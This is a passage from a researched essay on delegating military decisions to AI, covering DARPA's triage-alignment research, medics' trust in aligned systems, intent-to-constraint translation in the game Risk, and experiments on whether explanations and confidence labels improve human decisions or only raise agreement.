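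The comparison with subordinates weakens the claim about accountability least. If the captain shells the pumping station, his superiors can demand an explanation and a court martial can try him. The commander can also be asked why she trusted him. Nobody can put software on trial, and Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that when judgement is spread among programmers, data managers and officers, "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

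A commander can still delegate some decisions and answer for them, as she does whenever she sends out a captain. To answer for decisions she left to software, she would need to know enough about its limits to justify relying on it. Signing plans that she had no time to understand would not be enough.

Armies are still working out what this responsibility requires. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers units five sets of draft procedures because official doctrine does not yet include any. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published by War on the Rocks, urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements people should continue to make. It reports that Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and rank targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

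### What a captain has that a language model may lack

Recent language models come closest to matching the captain's common sense. Given the commander's intent and the map, a current model can often infer that shelling the pumping station would harm the town, even though the station lies outside the no-fire zone, and can ask her before going ahead. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, warns against uncritical reliance on AI but accepts that it can increasingly emulate parts of operational planning.

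But common sense covers only what almost everyone would agree on. A model can use it to infer that the town's water matters, but not how many days without water this commander would accept to cross a day earlier. A captain who has served under her for two years, and has perhaps watched her reroute an exercise to spare a farmer's field, can make a better guess. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* discusses mutual trust and implicit understanding alongside commander's intent. A headquarters could give a model a record of the commander's past decisions, but only if somebody had kept one with enough detail to show why she made them.

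Captains also differ from one another. If four captains each have a 30% chance of overlooking the pumping station, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four overlook it is less than 1%. Four copies of the same model, given the same order and map, will tend to overlook it together, so the chance could be close to 30%. The real difference is smaller, because officers who attended the same staff college also share some blind spots. Even so, a brigade that replaced several planners with one model would lose some of its protection against error.

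The captain also has a personal stake in the result. He may die at the ford, and he can refuse an unlawful order knowing that he may have to defend the refusal in court. A model can also refuse an order, but its developer shapes the grounds for refusal and can change them in the next version. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but that would not give them a personal stake in the result.

Lindsay leaves open how much judgement will stay human. He told Georgia Tech that armies have automated much of their action with mechanised forces and precision weapons, then data collection with satellites and sensors, and are now automating prediction. He asked when judgement would follow, or whether parts of it could never be automated. A machine might be able to take over some of the work of judgement without having values of its own. If a commander's choices follow a pattern, working out what she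 would choose is a prediction task, and machine learning is making prediction easier.

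## Can a person's judgement be captured in a form a machine can use?

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has tested whether software can learn to decide as a particular person would. Its In the Moment programme began in 2023 with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics often disagree about such cases, so developers have no agreed answers to train a system on. The programme instead measures how one medic decides and sets the software to match.

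DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) programme measures key decision-making attributes (KDMAs), which are tendencies in how a person decides hard cases, such as how much they prioritise their own safety. Attributes are separate from skill, since two equally good medics may differ over whether to run to a casualty under fire. The programme's hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, is that people will be more willing to trust software with such decisions if its attributes match theirs. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes, and in 2025 it invited small companies to look for ones that predict trust.

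If the method works, it weakens the tacit-knowledge argument for the fourth view, because a medic only has to make choices, not explain them or put numbers on her values.

### From choices to a profile

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how a team from the company SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell built profiles for the programme. Two of their attributes were "volume of life", which is how far a medic tries to save the largest number of people, and "quality of life", which is how far she favours patients likely to recover well. The method has four steps:

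1. Researchers write probes, which are short questions within a triage scenario that force a trade-off on one attribute. In one probe, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five responses.
2. The medic answers a series of probes under time pressure.
3. The researchers score each answer from low to high on the attribute. Treating several moderately injured soldiers before one who will probably die scores high on volume of life.
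4. They turn the scores into a probability distribution, which shows how often the medic answers at each level.

A distribution preserves differences that an average hides. A medic who always gives middling answers and one who switches between the two extremes can both average 0.5. In a small internal test, Cohn and colleagues found that distributions spread alignment scores out, whereas single-number targets put most scores between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems built to match the target ideally.

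Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. To make up for this, they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each observed score and adds the bumps together into a smooth curve. Smoothing adds no information about the medic, even though the curve from six answers looks as complete as one from 50.

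Suppose a medic would choose the option that saves more lives in 70% of cases. If she answers six probes, there is about a one in four chance that she chooses it three times or fewer, which would make her look undecided or even opposed to it. If she answers 40, the chance that she chooses it half the time or less is under 1%.

More probes take more of people's time. Forty probes on each of five attributes make 200 hard questions, or nearly seven hours at two minutes each. A medic might do that once, but it is a lot to ask of a brigade commander, especially if she has to redo the profile when she moves to a different kind of operation.

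Cohn and colleagues assume that a person's attributes are stable even when her behaviour changes, so she would not need a new profile each time. In their example, a medic who wants to save the most lives first treats the patients with the best chances, then the critical ones once enough people are safe. They count this as one value expressed in two ways. That is plausible, but it makes the assumption hard to disprove, since researchers could explain almost any change of behaviour in the same way. To test it, they would have to state in advance which changes would count against it.

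### Comparing two profiles

To measure how closely a system matches a medic, the SoarTech team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Let P be the share of the medic's answers at each level, Q the system's share, and M the average of the two. Then:

> JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

Σ means summing over all levels, and a level with a share of zero adds nothing. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table compares a medic's answers on volume of life with those of two systems, using three levels for simplicity.

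| | Low | Middle | High | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 |
| System A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.016 |
| System B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.286 |

For system B, the averages M are 35%, 30% and 35%. The medic's sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.35), which is −0.181 + 0 + 0.467 = 0.286. System B gave the same percentages as the medic in reverse order, so its sum is also 0.286, and so is the average of the two. System A's answers are much closer to the medic's than system B's are.

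The measure is seriously limited because it compares overall patterns rather than individual decisions. Suppose ten probes each have a high and a low answer, and the medic and the system both choose the high one six times. Their distributions are identical, so the divergence is 0. But if the system chooses high on all four probes where the medic chose low, they agree on only two of the ten. A system can therefore score perfectly and still, in the medic's view, treat the wrong patient most of the time. Counting matching decisions would reveal this.

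### Choosing as the medic would

A profile is useful only if the software can act on it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this on 62 written triage scenarios, using a prompt that told a language model to decide with, for example, high or low risk aversion. The best model, a version of Llama 2, picked the matching option about 85% of the time, compared with 50% without the instruction. To reach 85%, the researchers had to sample the model repeatedly with both the desired prompt and its opposite, and count each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against the option it chose.

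Those figures are little evidence about medics, because each scenario's writer decided which option counted as risk-averse and the researchers designed the labels to be obvious to people. The test shows that a language model can recognise risk aversion in a written option, which is much easier than predicting what a particular medic would do.

Kitware, the software company that developed this system, later stopped letting the language model choose. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use the model as a judge that scores the options and leave the choice to a simple calculation:

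1. For each attribute, the prompt gives the model a definition and five similar cases with scores.
2. The model writes a reason and then a score for every option, looking at all of them together.
3. The software can repeat this five times and average the scores.
4. A program calculates how far each option's scores are from the person's profile and picks the nearest. With two attributes, the distance is √((a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)²), where a is the option's score and t is the person's target.

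This version uses one target number per attribute instead of a distribution. Suppose a medic's profile has a target of 0.3 for personal safety and 0.7 for searching for new casualties rather than staying with the current one. She is bandaging a soldier behind a wall when someone shouts for help from open ground.

| Option | Personal safety | Searching | Distance from her profile |
|---|---|---|---|
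| Run to the shouting casualty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Stay behind the wall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Finish the bandage, then crawl along the wall | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The software picks the third option. If the language model had scored that option's safety as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the option's distance would have been 0.32, and the software would have chosen to send someone running into the open. A reviewer can see the scores and find the decisive one. But the distance does not measure whether the soldier behind the wall will bleed to death. The calculation finds the option most like the medic, so every option on the list must be medically sound before it starts.

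Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same approach in the company's triage work for DARPA. A second phase of the programme, from April 2025, extends it to cyber defence and to decisions that involve several attributes. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) adds a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to each case. In the example, personal safety would count for much less if the shouting came from the next bed in a hospital.

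### Do medics trust a system that decides as they do?

The SoarTech team needed three studies to find a link between alignment and trust. The first, with ten participants, tested only whether people differ in measurable ways. The participants' answers seemed to form groups, but so few points can look grouped by chance.

The second study had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. They saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. Some decisions came from a language model, and others from a program that retrieves and adapts similar past cases. Alignment did not significantly predict trust on either volume of life or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues attribute this partly to having few probes and partly to scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities.

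For the third study, the researchers made several changes at once. They added injury severity scores to the scenarios, showed participants the options the system had rejected, and tried a new way of building distributions from limited answers. They also cut each scenario to six probes, although they had partly attributed their earlier null result to having only 12 per attribute. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not reliably for quality of life.

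The team then rescored the answers by comparing each person with a larger group who had answered the same probes. With the new scores, both attributes predicted trust. The method is reasonable, since a group's answers show what a choice usually reveals about a person. But the team developed it after seeing that quality of life had not predicted trust, and tested it on the same data. The result has to be confirmed with new participants, because researchers can revise a measure until it works on the data they already have.

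Other work from the programme partly does this. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, alignment predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The second used more realistic medicine and added two kinds of AI. Alignment again predicted trust, as well as willingness to use the AI.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present a further evaluation with military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, of whom 52 were combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

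- **Merit focus:** how far someone gives priority to patients who are not to blame for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone gives priority to patients connected to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

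After measuring each participant, the researchers showed them decisions from systems that were closely aligned with them, badly aligned or not aligned to anyone in particular (the baseline). Participants then rated their trust in each system. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the systems matched one attribute and .23 when they matched several, and both were statistically significant. When participants chose between the aligned system and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

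The evaluation also found that participants' questionnaire scores predicted how they behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients and how they responded to threats. This is encouraging because people often describe themselves as braver or fairer than they are. McVay and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were, so a profile might indicate only a slight tendency.

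*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes later trials of the same methods, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran in Colchester and Oxfordshire in October 2025. The medics learned only after the exercise that the decision-maker was an AI. The SoarTech participants also did not know whether they were judging people or software. Hiding the source is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the decisions, but a medic might be less willing to delegate if she knew that software would be making the decisions. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

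### What the trust scores mean

A correlation of .22 is weak. Differences in alignment account for about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two trust ratings picked at random, the one for the better-aligned system is higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers deliberately included badly aligned systems, which probably made the correlation larger than it would be in practice. Inaccurate profiles would have the opposite effect and make the link look weaker than it is.

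The 85% measures which of two systems participants chose, so it can look much stronger than the correlation even if they trusted neither system much. Participants had to pick one. Someone who rated the aligned system 2.1 out of 5 and the baseline 2.0 would count towards the 85%, even though she might have refused to delegate to either. People also differ in how readily they trust anything, which weakens the correlation across participants but largely cancels out when each participant compares two systems. Alignment can therefore decide most choices between two systems without having much effect on how far people trust them.

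Kitware has described the programme's target in two ways that readers could easily confuse. In one account, the target is to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. In the other, it is to raise the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. The evaluation's result matches the first target but provides no evidence for the second, because the forced choice did not let participants keep the decision for themselves.

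Even complete trust in a system would not show that it decides well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation has to balance a system's values against its accuracy and the actions open to it. Suppose system A shares a medic's priorities in 95% of cases but misreads the injuries in 25%. System B shares her priorities in 80% of cases and misreads the injuries in 5%. If the two kinds of error are independent, A gets both the priorities and the injuries right in about 71% of cases and B in 76%. She should choose B, although A shares her priorities more often.

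The programme was not designed to measure this. It deliberately uses cases with no agreed answer, so nobody can mark the decisions as right or wrong. That is a fair way to study values, but in the field a system would have to handle both hard and easy cases. A medic who trusts it because its choices match her priorities may not notice when it mixes up two blood pressure readings.

### When a profile conflicts with the law

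Some attributes would be unlawful to copy. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded and sick members of armed forces, including enemy soldiers, are treated. A medic with a high affiliation focus tends to treat soldiers from her own unit first. If a wounded enemy needs treatment more urgently, software that matches her profile perfectly will break this rule and receive a higher alignment score than software that obeys it.

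Merit focus raises the same problem. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has injured a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse. An unaligned language model treats the thief first, but with "moral desert" set to high, it treats the bystander first because he has more "moral merit". The example shows that the setting works. If the two were soldiers protected by the Convention, it would also show the software putting blame ahead of medical need.

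One possible defence is that researchers need to measure such tendencies because medics have them. Dstl also describes affiliation as a choice between patients with comparable injuries, where medical need does not decide the order. Measuring the tendency is harmless, and may help an army find out which medics need more training in the law. Letting software act on it is a problem because an army could copy one medic's profile to a hundred aid posts, extending her bias far beyond the patients she treats.

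The obvious remedy is a hard constraint that would make the software rank patients by medical urgency first and use the profile only to choose between equally urgent patients. Suppose an enemy soldier is bleeding heavily, and a soldier from the medic's unit and one from another unit have similar broken legs. The constraint puts the enemy soldier first. The profile could then put the soldier from the medic's unit second, but even that is hard to defend under a rule that allows only medical reasons. The software could instead choose whoever is nearer, or choose at random.

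Cohn and colleagues accept that personalisation needs limits. They warn that a strong preference for quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority, and that a system following one person's style could depart from medical standards. They want profiles to complement official doctrine without overriding it. Such limits would still leave room for individual judgement on personal safety and search-or-stay, since these mostly concern the risks a medic takes and where she goes, but very little on merit and affiliation. Researchers would have to compare aligned systems with and without the limits to see how much the limits reduce trust.

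### From a written strategy to goals and constraints

Triage profiles use people's choices to infer what they want. Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried using people's words instead, which is closer to how a commander states her intent. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and fight for territory.

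The researchers recruited 230 people online and collected 1,053 examples. For each example, a player saw where two opponents had placed their troops on a map of 21 territories, then placed 14 troops of their own. The player rated six goals from −100 to 100. For example, a rating of 100 for "maximize battles" meant fighting as often as possible. The player also chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent, and described the whole strategy in a paragraph that averaged 99 words.

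Tambwekar and colleagues trained a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the paragraph and the troop placements. To simplify the task, they divided each goal's scale into five bands and had the model predict the band. They also added 4,000 artificial examples to the training data. The model did better than the average human interpreter, and better than ChatGPT on 30 examples held back for testing, though the comparison with ChatGPT is now out of date. If human readers often miss what a player meant, the paragraph alone probably doesn't contain enough information, and the model may have done better partly by learning how players of this game usually think.

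The result is less relevant to a headquarters than it seems, because the model was given the player's troop placements and so was partly inferring the reasons for a decision the player had already made. A commander needs software to identify her intent before anyone moves. The players also had to express their intent through six goals and a fixed list of possible constraints. If a player wanted to leave a weak opponent alone out of sympathy, and none of the goals covered that, the data would not show it and the model could not be marked wrong for missing it.

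Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the same researchers, have since moved from interpreting strategies to acting on them. In *Constraints-of-Thought*, a language model turns a written strategy into pairs, each with an intent in plain words and a constraint that a program can check. One pair joins the intent "Reinforce a border to deter enemy" with the constraint "Place 5 troops on Territory A". A search program then looks for a good plan and discards moves that break the constraint before exploring them. Finally, a checker removes any remaining actions that the constraints don't support, even if this leaves the plan incomplete.

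The researchers scored the resulting troop placements against those of human players by how many troops would have to move, and how far, to turn one placement into the other. Lower scores are better. The table gives results for two of the six language models they tested.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | 0.54 | 0.56 |
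| Constraints without a search | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Search without constraints | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Search with constraints | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Constraints made the search much better, but the full method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by only 0.02 or 0.03. The newer model did no better than the older one with the full method, so progress in language models may not be enough to close the gap. Players in a separate study found the system more transparent and better aligned with their strategies when they could see the pairs. The pairs can serve as a kind of back brief, since a player can correct a constraint before the software acts on it.

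However, a plan can still satisfy a constraint and fail the intent behind it. A checker can confirm that five troops are on Territory A, but it can't determine whether they deter anyone. They won't deter an opponent who has just placed 20 troops next door. The river brigade had the same problem with the pumping station outside the no-fire zone.

### What would settle the dispute

Supporters and critics of advance specification disagree partly about how well a record of someone's past choices or words predicts what she would want in a case nobody planned for. Researchers can test this, but the experiments so far mostly measure trust or use cases built around the same attributes as the profile. A better test would compare individual decisions.

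Researchers could profile a large group of medics with at least 40 probes per attribute, then bring them back a month later for new cases. Half of the new cases would depend on the measured attributes, and the other half on something the profile leaves out, such as a casualty who refuses treatment or a report that the nearest hospital has closed. The software would predict each medic's choice before she made it.

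The software's predictions should be compared with two benchmarks. The first is how often the medic makes the same choice when she sees a case again, because software can't be expected to predict her choices better than she can repeat them. The second is how well a colleague predicts her choices, and Shattuck and Woods's results suggest that colleagues may not do this very well.

Suppose medics repeat their own choices 85% of the time, colleagues predict 60% of the medics' choices, and the software predicts 80% in the first half and 45% in the second. The profile would have captured the medics' judgement about the trade-offs it measured, and the fourth view would be right about the rest. If the software also beat colleagues in the second half, it would be much harder to claim that people must make these judgements afresh each time. If it did worse than colleagues even in the first half, armies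 would have little reason to build profiles.

A second experiment should measure medics' trust in a system separately from the quality of its decisions. Researchers could give some closely aligned systems a known fault, such as overlooking internal bleeding, and see whether medics still preferred them to less aligned systems without the fault. Doctors who did not know where each decision came from would judge whether it was medically sound and lawful. If medics kept choosing the faulty systems, a high alignment score would be a reason to check a system more closely rather than delegate to it.

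Neither experiment would settle whether the results apply to commanders. Cohn and colleagues expect their method to extend to command and control and to rules of engagement, but their experiments cover only triage. To find out, researchers could have brigade commanders write their intent for a river crossing, use software to turn it into goals and constraints, and then change the scenario so that refugees fill the town or the ford floods. The software would choose a new plan, and each commander would choose one without seeing the software's choice. The researchers would then count how often the software chose a plan the commander would accept, and how often it correctly flagged a need to consult the commander.

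## Do explanations improve decisions or only raise trust?

A commander deciding whether to accept a plan can use an explanation to check the software's reasoning. At the river, a note that the soil data is three years old might stop her from sending tanks onto a muddy bank. Supporters of the third view, who want engineers to design person and machine as one team, expect explanations to improve decisions this way. Sceptics suspect that explanations mainly make people more comfortable with whatever the software recommends.

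The dispute is hard to follow because studies often mix three outcomes. Trust is usually a rating on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often a person accepts the software's recommendations. Correct decisions depend on both how often the person accepts correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. If the software wrongly rates a river bank as firm enough for tanks, and a well-written explanation persuades the commander to send them, her trust and agreement both rise even though the decision is wrong and the tanks get stuck.

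### Trust without a right answer

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a triage experiment for DARPA's In the Moment programme with 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made choices in four written scenarios. They then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario, and rated how much they trusted it. One group could press a button to read an explanation, a second saw it immediately, and a third got none.

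Participants' trust rose when the decision-maker made the same choice they did, with the odds of a higher rating 1.87 times as high (p = .02). The effect of explanations was uncertain. Participants who received no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of a higher rating compared with those who could press a button to see one (p = .10). The reported standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.38 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with either a large drop in trust or none. Showing the explanation immediately instead of behind a button made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.94, p = .82), though Smith and colleagues do not report how many people pressed the button.

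Their figures do not support their conclusion that explanations help most when people already agree with the system. The tests for this pattern were far from significant, and the estimates point the other way. Compared with the button group, having no explanation cut the odds of a higher rating by about 36% when the decision-maker had made the opposite choice and by about 10% when it had made the same one.

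Even a clearer result would have been only about trust, because the scenarios had no agreed right answers to judge decisions against. Trust also depends on more than the software's quality. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes research in which trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information on the screen. If people trust a system mostly because it agrees with them, they will trust it least when it disagrees, which is when it could correct their mistakes.

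### When more agreement does harm

Suppose software identifies 100 vehicles as missile launchers and recommends striking them, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Without explanations, officers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
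| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Total errors | 24 | 20 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong one costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 96 | 128 |

The explanations reduce total errors from 24 to 20, preventing eight missed launchers but causing four more wrong strikes. If hitting the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as letting a launcher go, the total harm rises by a third. The explanations do more harm than good whenever a wrong strike is more than twice as bad as a missed launcher. Somebody has to judge how bad each error is, and a researcher who reports only overall accuracy has treated the two as equal, perhaps without meaning to.

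The officers with explanations are right 80 times out of 100, the same as if they had accepted every recommendation unread. Accepting every recommendation would have led to much worse mistakes, because all 20 would have been wrong strikes, but accuracy alone does not show this difference.

The answer also depends on how accurate the software is. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same changes in acceptance would prevent nine or ten missed launchers for each additional wrong strike. The explanations would be worth having unless a wrong strike was more than 9.5 times as bad as a missed launcher. An explanation that increases agreement is therefore safest on a very reliable system, although people probably want explanations most when they doubt the system.

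### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Experiments in which people direct several unmanned vehicles provide better evidence, because the researchers know which recommendations are right. The task was military, but many participants were students.

Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants acting as operators chose between the software's first and second choice of plan on eight missions at each level. The first choice was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with transparency. Workload and response time did not rise, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

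*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows where the improvement comes from. In the study, 131 Australian students chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain on a vehicle's route. The software recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time.

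On half of the missions, the display showed only how the software had weighted the three criteria. On the other half, it also showed each vehicle's calculated scores and the conditions behind them. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a student who checked the graph against the map could find the mistake. These are the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels:

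| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The students became faster, felt less busy and accepted more good advice. They were no better at catching bad advice, even though the graph exposed the software's mistakes, but unlike the invented explanations, the display did not lead them to accept more of it. Errors fell from about 18 to 14 per 100 missions. If each acceptance of wrong advice counts as ten errors and each rejection of right advice as one, the total fell from about 81 to 74.

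The advice seems to have done little to improve the students' choices. In earlier practice missions without advice, the same students chose the better vehicle 84% of the time. With advice, they did so about 82% of the time when transparency was low and about 86% when it was high. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first, but it suggests that the low-transparency advice mostly saved time.

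Results from other experiments are mixed on whether transparency helps people reject bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice. A review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes another in which people got better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of such experiments, which found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and greater dependence on the automation. Transparency therefore does more than raise trust, but it is unclear whether it helps people catch mistakes, which is the main reason to keep a person in the loop.

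People may miss mistakes because they stop checking once an answer is on the screen. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by separating the extra information from the recommendation. Their 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but worse at noticing when the information on the display was wrong. The extra information significantly improved the students' choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendations would not have helped.

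### What pooled results show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores, so that studies of different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to them.

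The result depended much more on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

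The hotel-review results also show why a gain over unaided people is weak evidence that explanations help people reason. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often, even an explanation they never read, would have tended to raise their scores from 55% towards 73%. To show that an explanation helps people reason, a study has to find that they reject more of the wrong advice or score higher than the AI.

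Two papers from autumn 2026 revise the 2024 findings. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the same studies to check whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimated effect on this comparison was positive (g = 0.30), though its plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

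Feedback could plausibly have this effect. A planner who has seen the software fail three times on old soil data knows to check for old data in the fourth explanation. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies gave feedback to only some participants. The effect does fit the vehicle experiment, in which Tatasciore and colleagues told students after each mission whether they and the software had been right. A commander gets much less feedback, because if she picks plan B, she never finds out how plan A would have gone.

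In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents did most of the work, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of it. The update pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). But this time, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = .002).

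This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the reported link concerns gains over unaided people, which could come just from agreeing more often with a strong AI. Only 171 of the results include a score for the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

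### Doctors and language models

In medicine, wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same paper cites other work in which people gave too little weight to AI that was right. An explanation for doctors therefore has to correct both mistakes, and one that only made them more willing to follow the AI would also make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

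Extra caution improves decisions only if it leads people to reject more of the wrong advice. A doctor who hesitates equally over every X-ray just works more slowly. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to check X-rays for broken bones with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. Participants took longer when the advice was labelled as the algorithm's, even when the alternative was an expert radiologist. A model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before deciding, though they did not seem to consider the algorithm less reliable.

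Language models raise a further problem because they can write a fluent case for almost any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions that came with explanations of varying persuasiveness. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations, and lower with explanations designed to be either extremely persuasive or less persuasive. The comparison was exploratory, but it gives no reason to think that more persuasive explanations lead to better decisions. One line stating that the crossing time assumes firm ground is more useful to a planner than three fluent paragraphs in favour of plan A, because she can check that assumption.

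Designers also can't rely on users to tell them which explanations work. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people approved or rejected loan applications. They were no more accurate with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction than with other kinds of AI help. They found counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the AI to reach another answer, harder to understand. Yet these explanations reduced mental effort and increased reliance on the AI, particularly when it was right. A counterfactual for the river might read "Plan B would rank first if the bank took an hour longer to cross."

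### Showing how unsure the software is

If ordinary explanations don't reliably help people catch mistakes, designers could instead show how likely the software is to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise a study in which McGuirl and Sarter tried this with pilots who had to respond to ice building up on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw its confidence made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

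Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of their own students a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both labels were accurate. The labels changed what students did without improving their results overall:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
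| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |

The students checked advice more carefully when it was labeled uncertain, but they accepted more mistakes in advice labeled confident. Those mistakes are the most dangerous kind for a targeting officer, because the label gives her a reason not to check the advice again.

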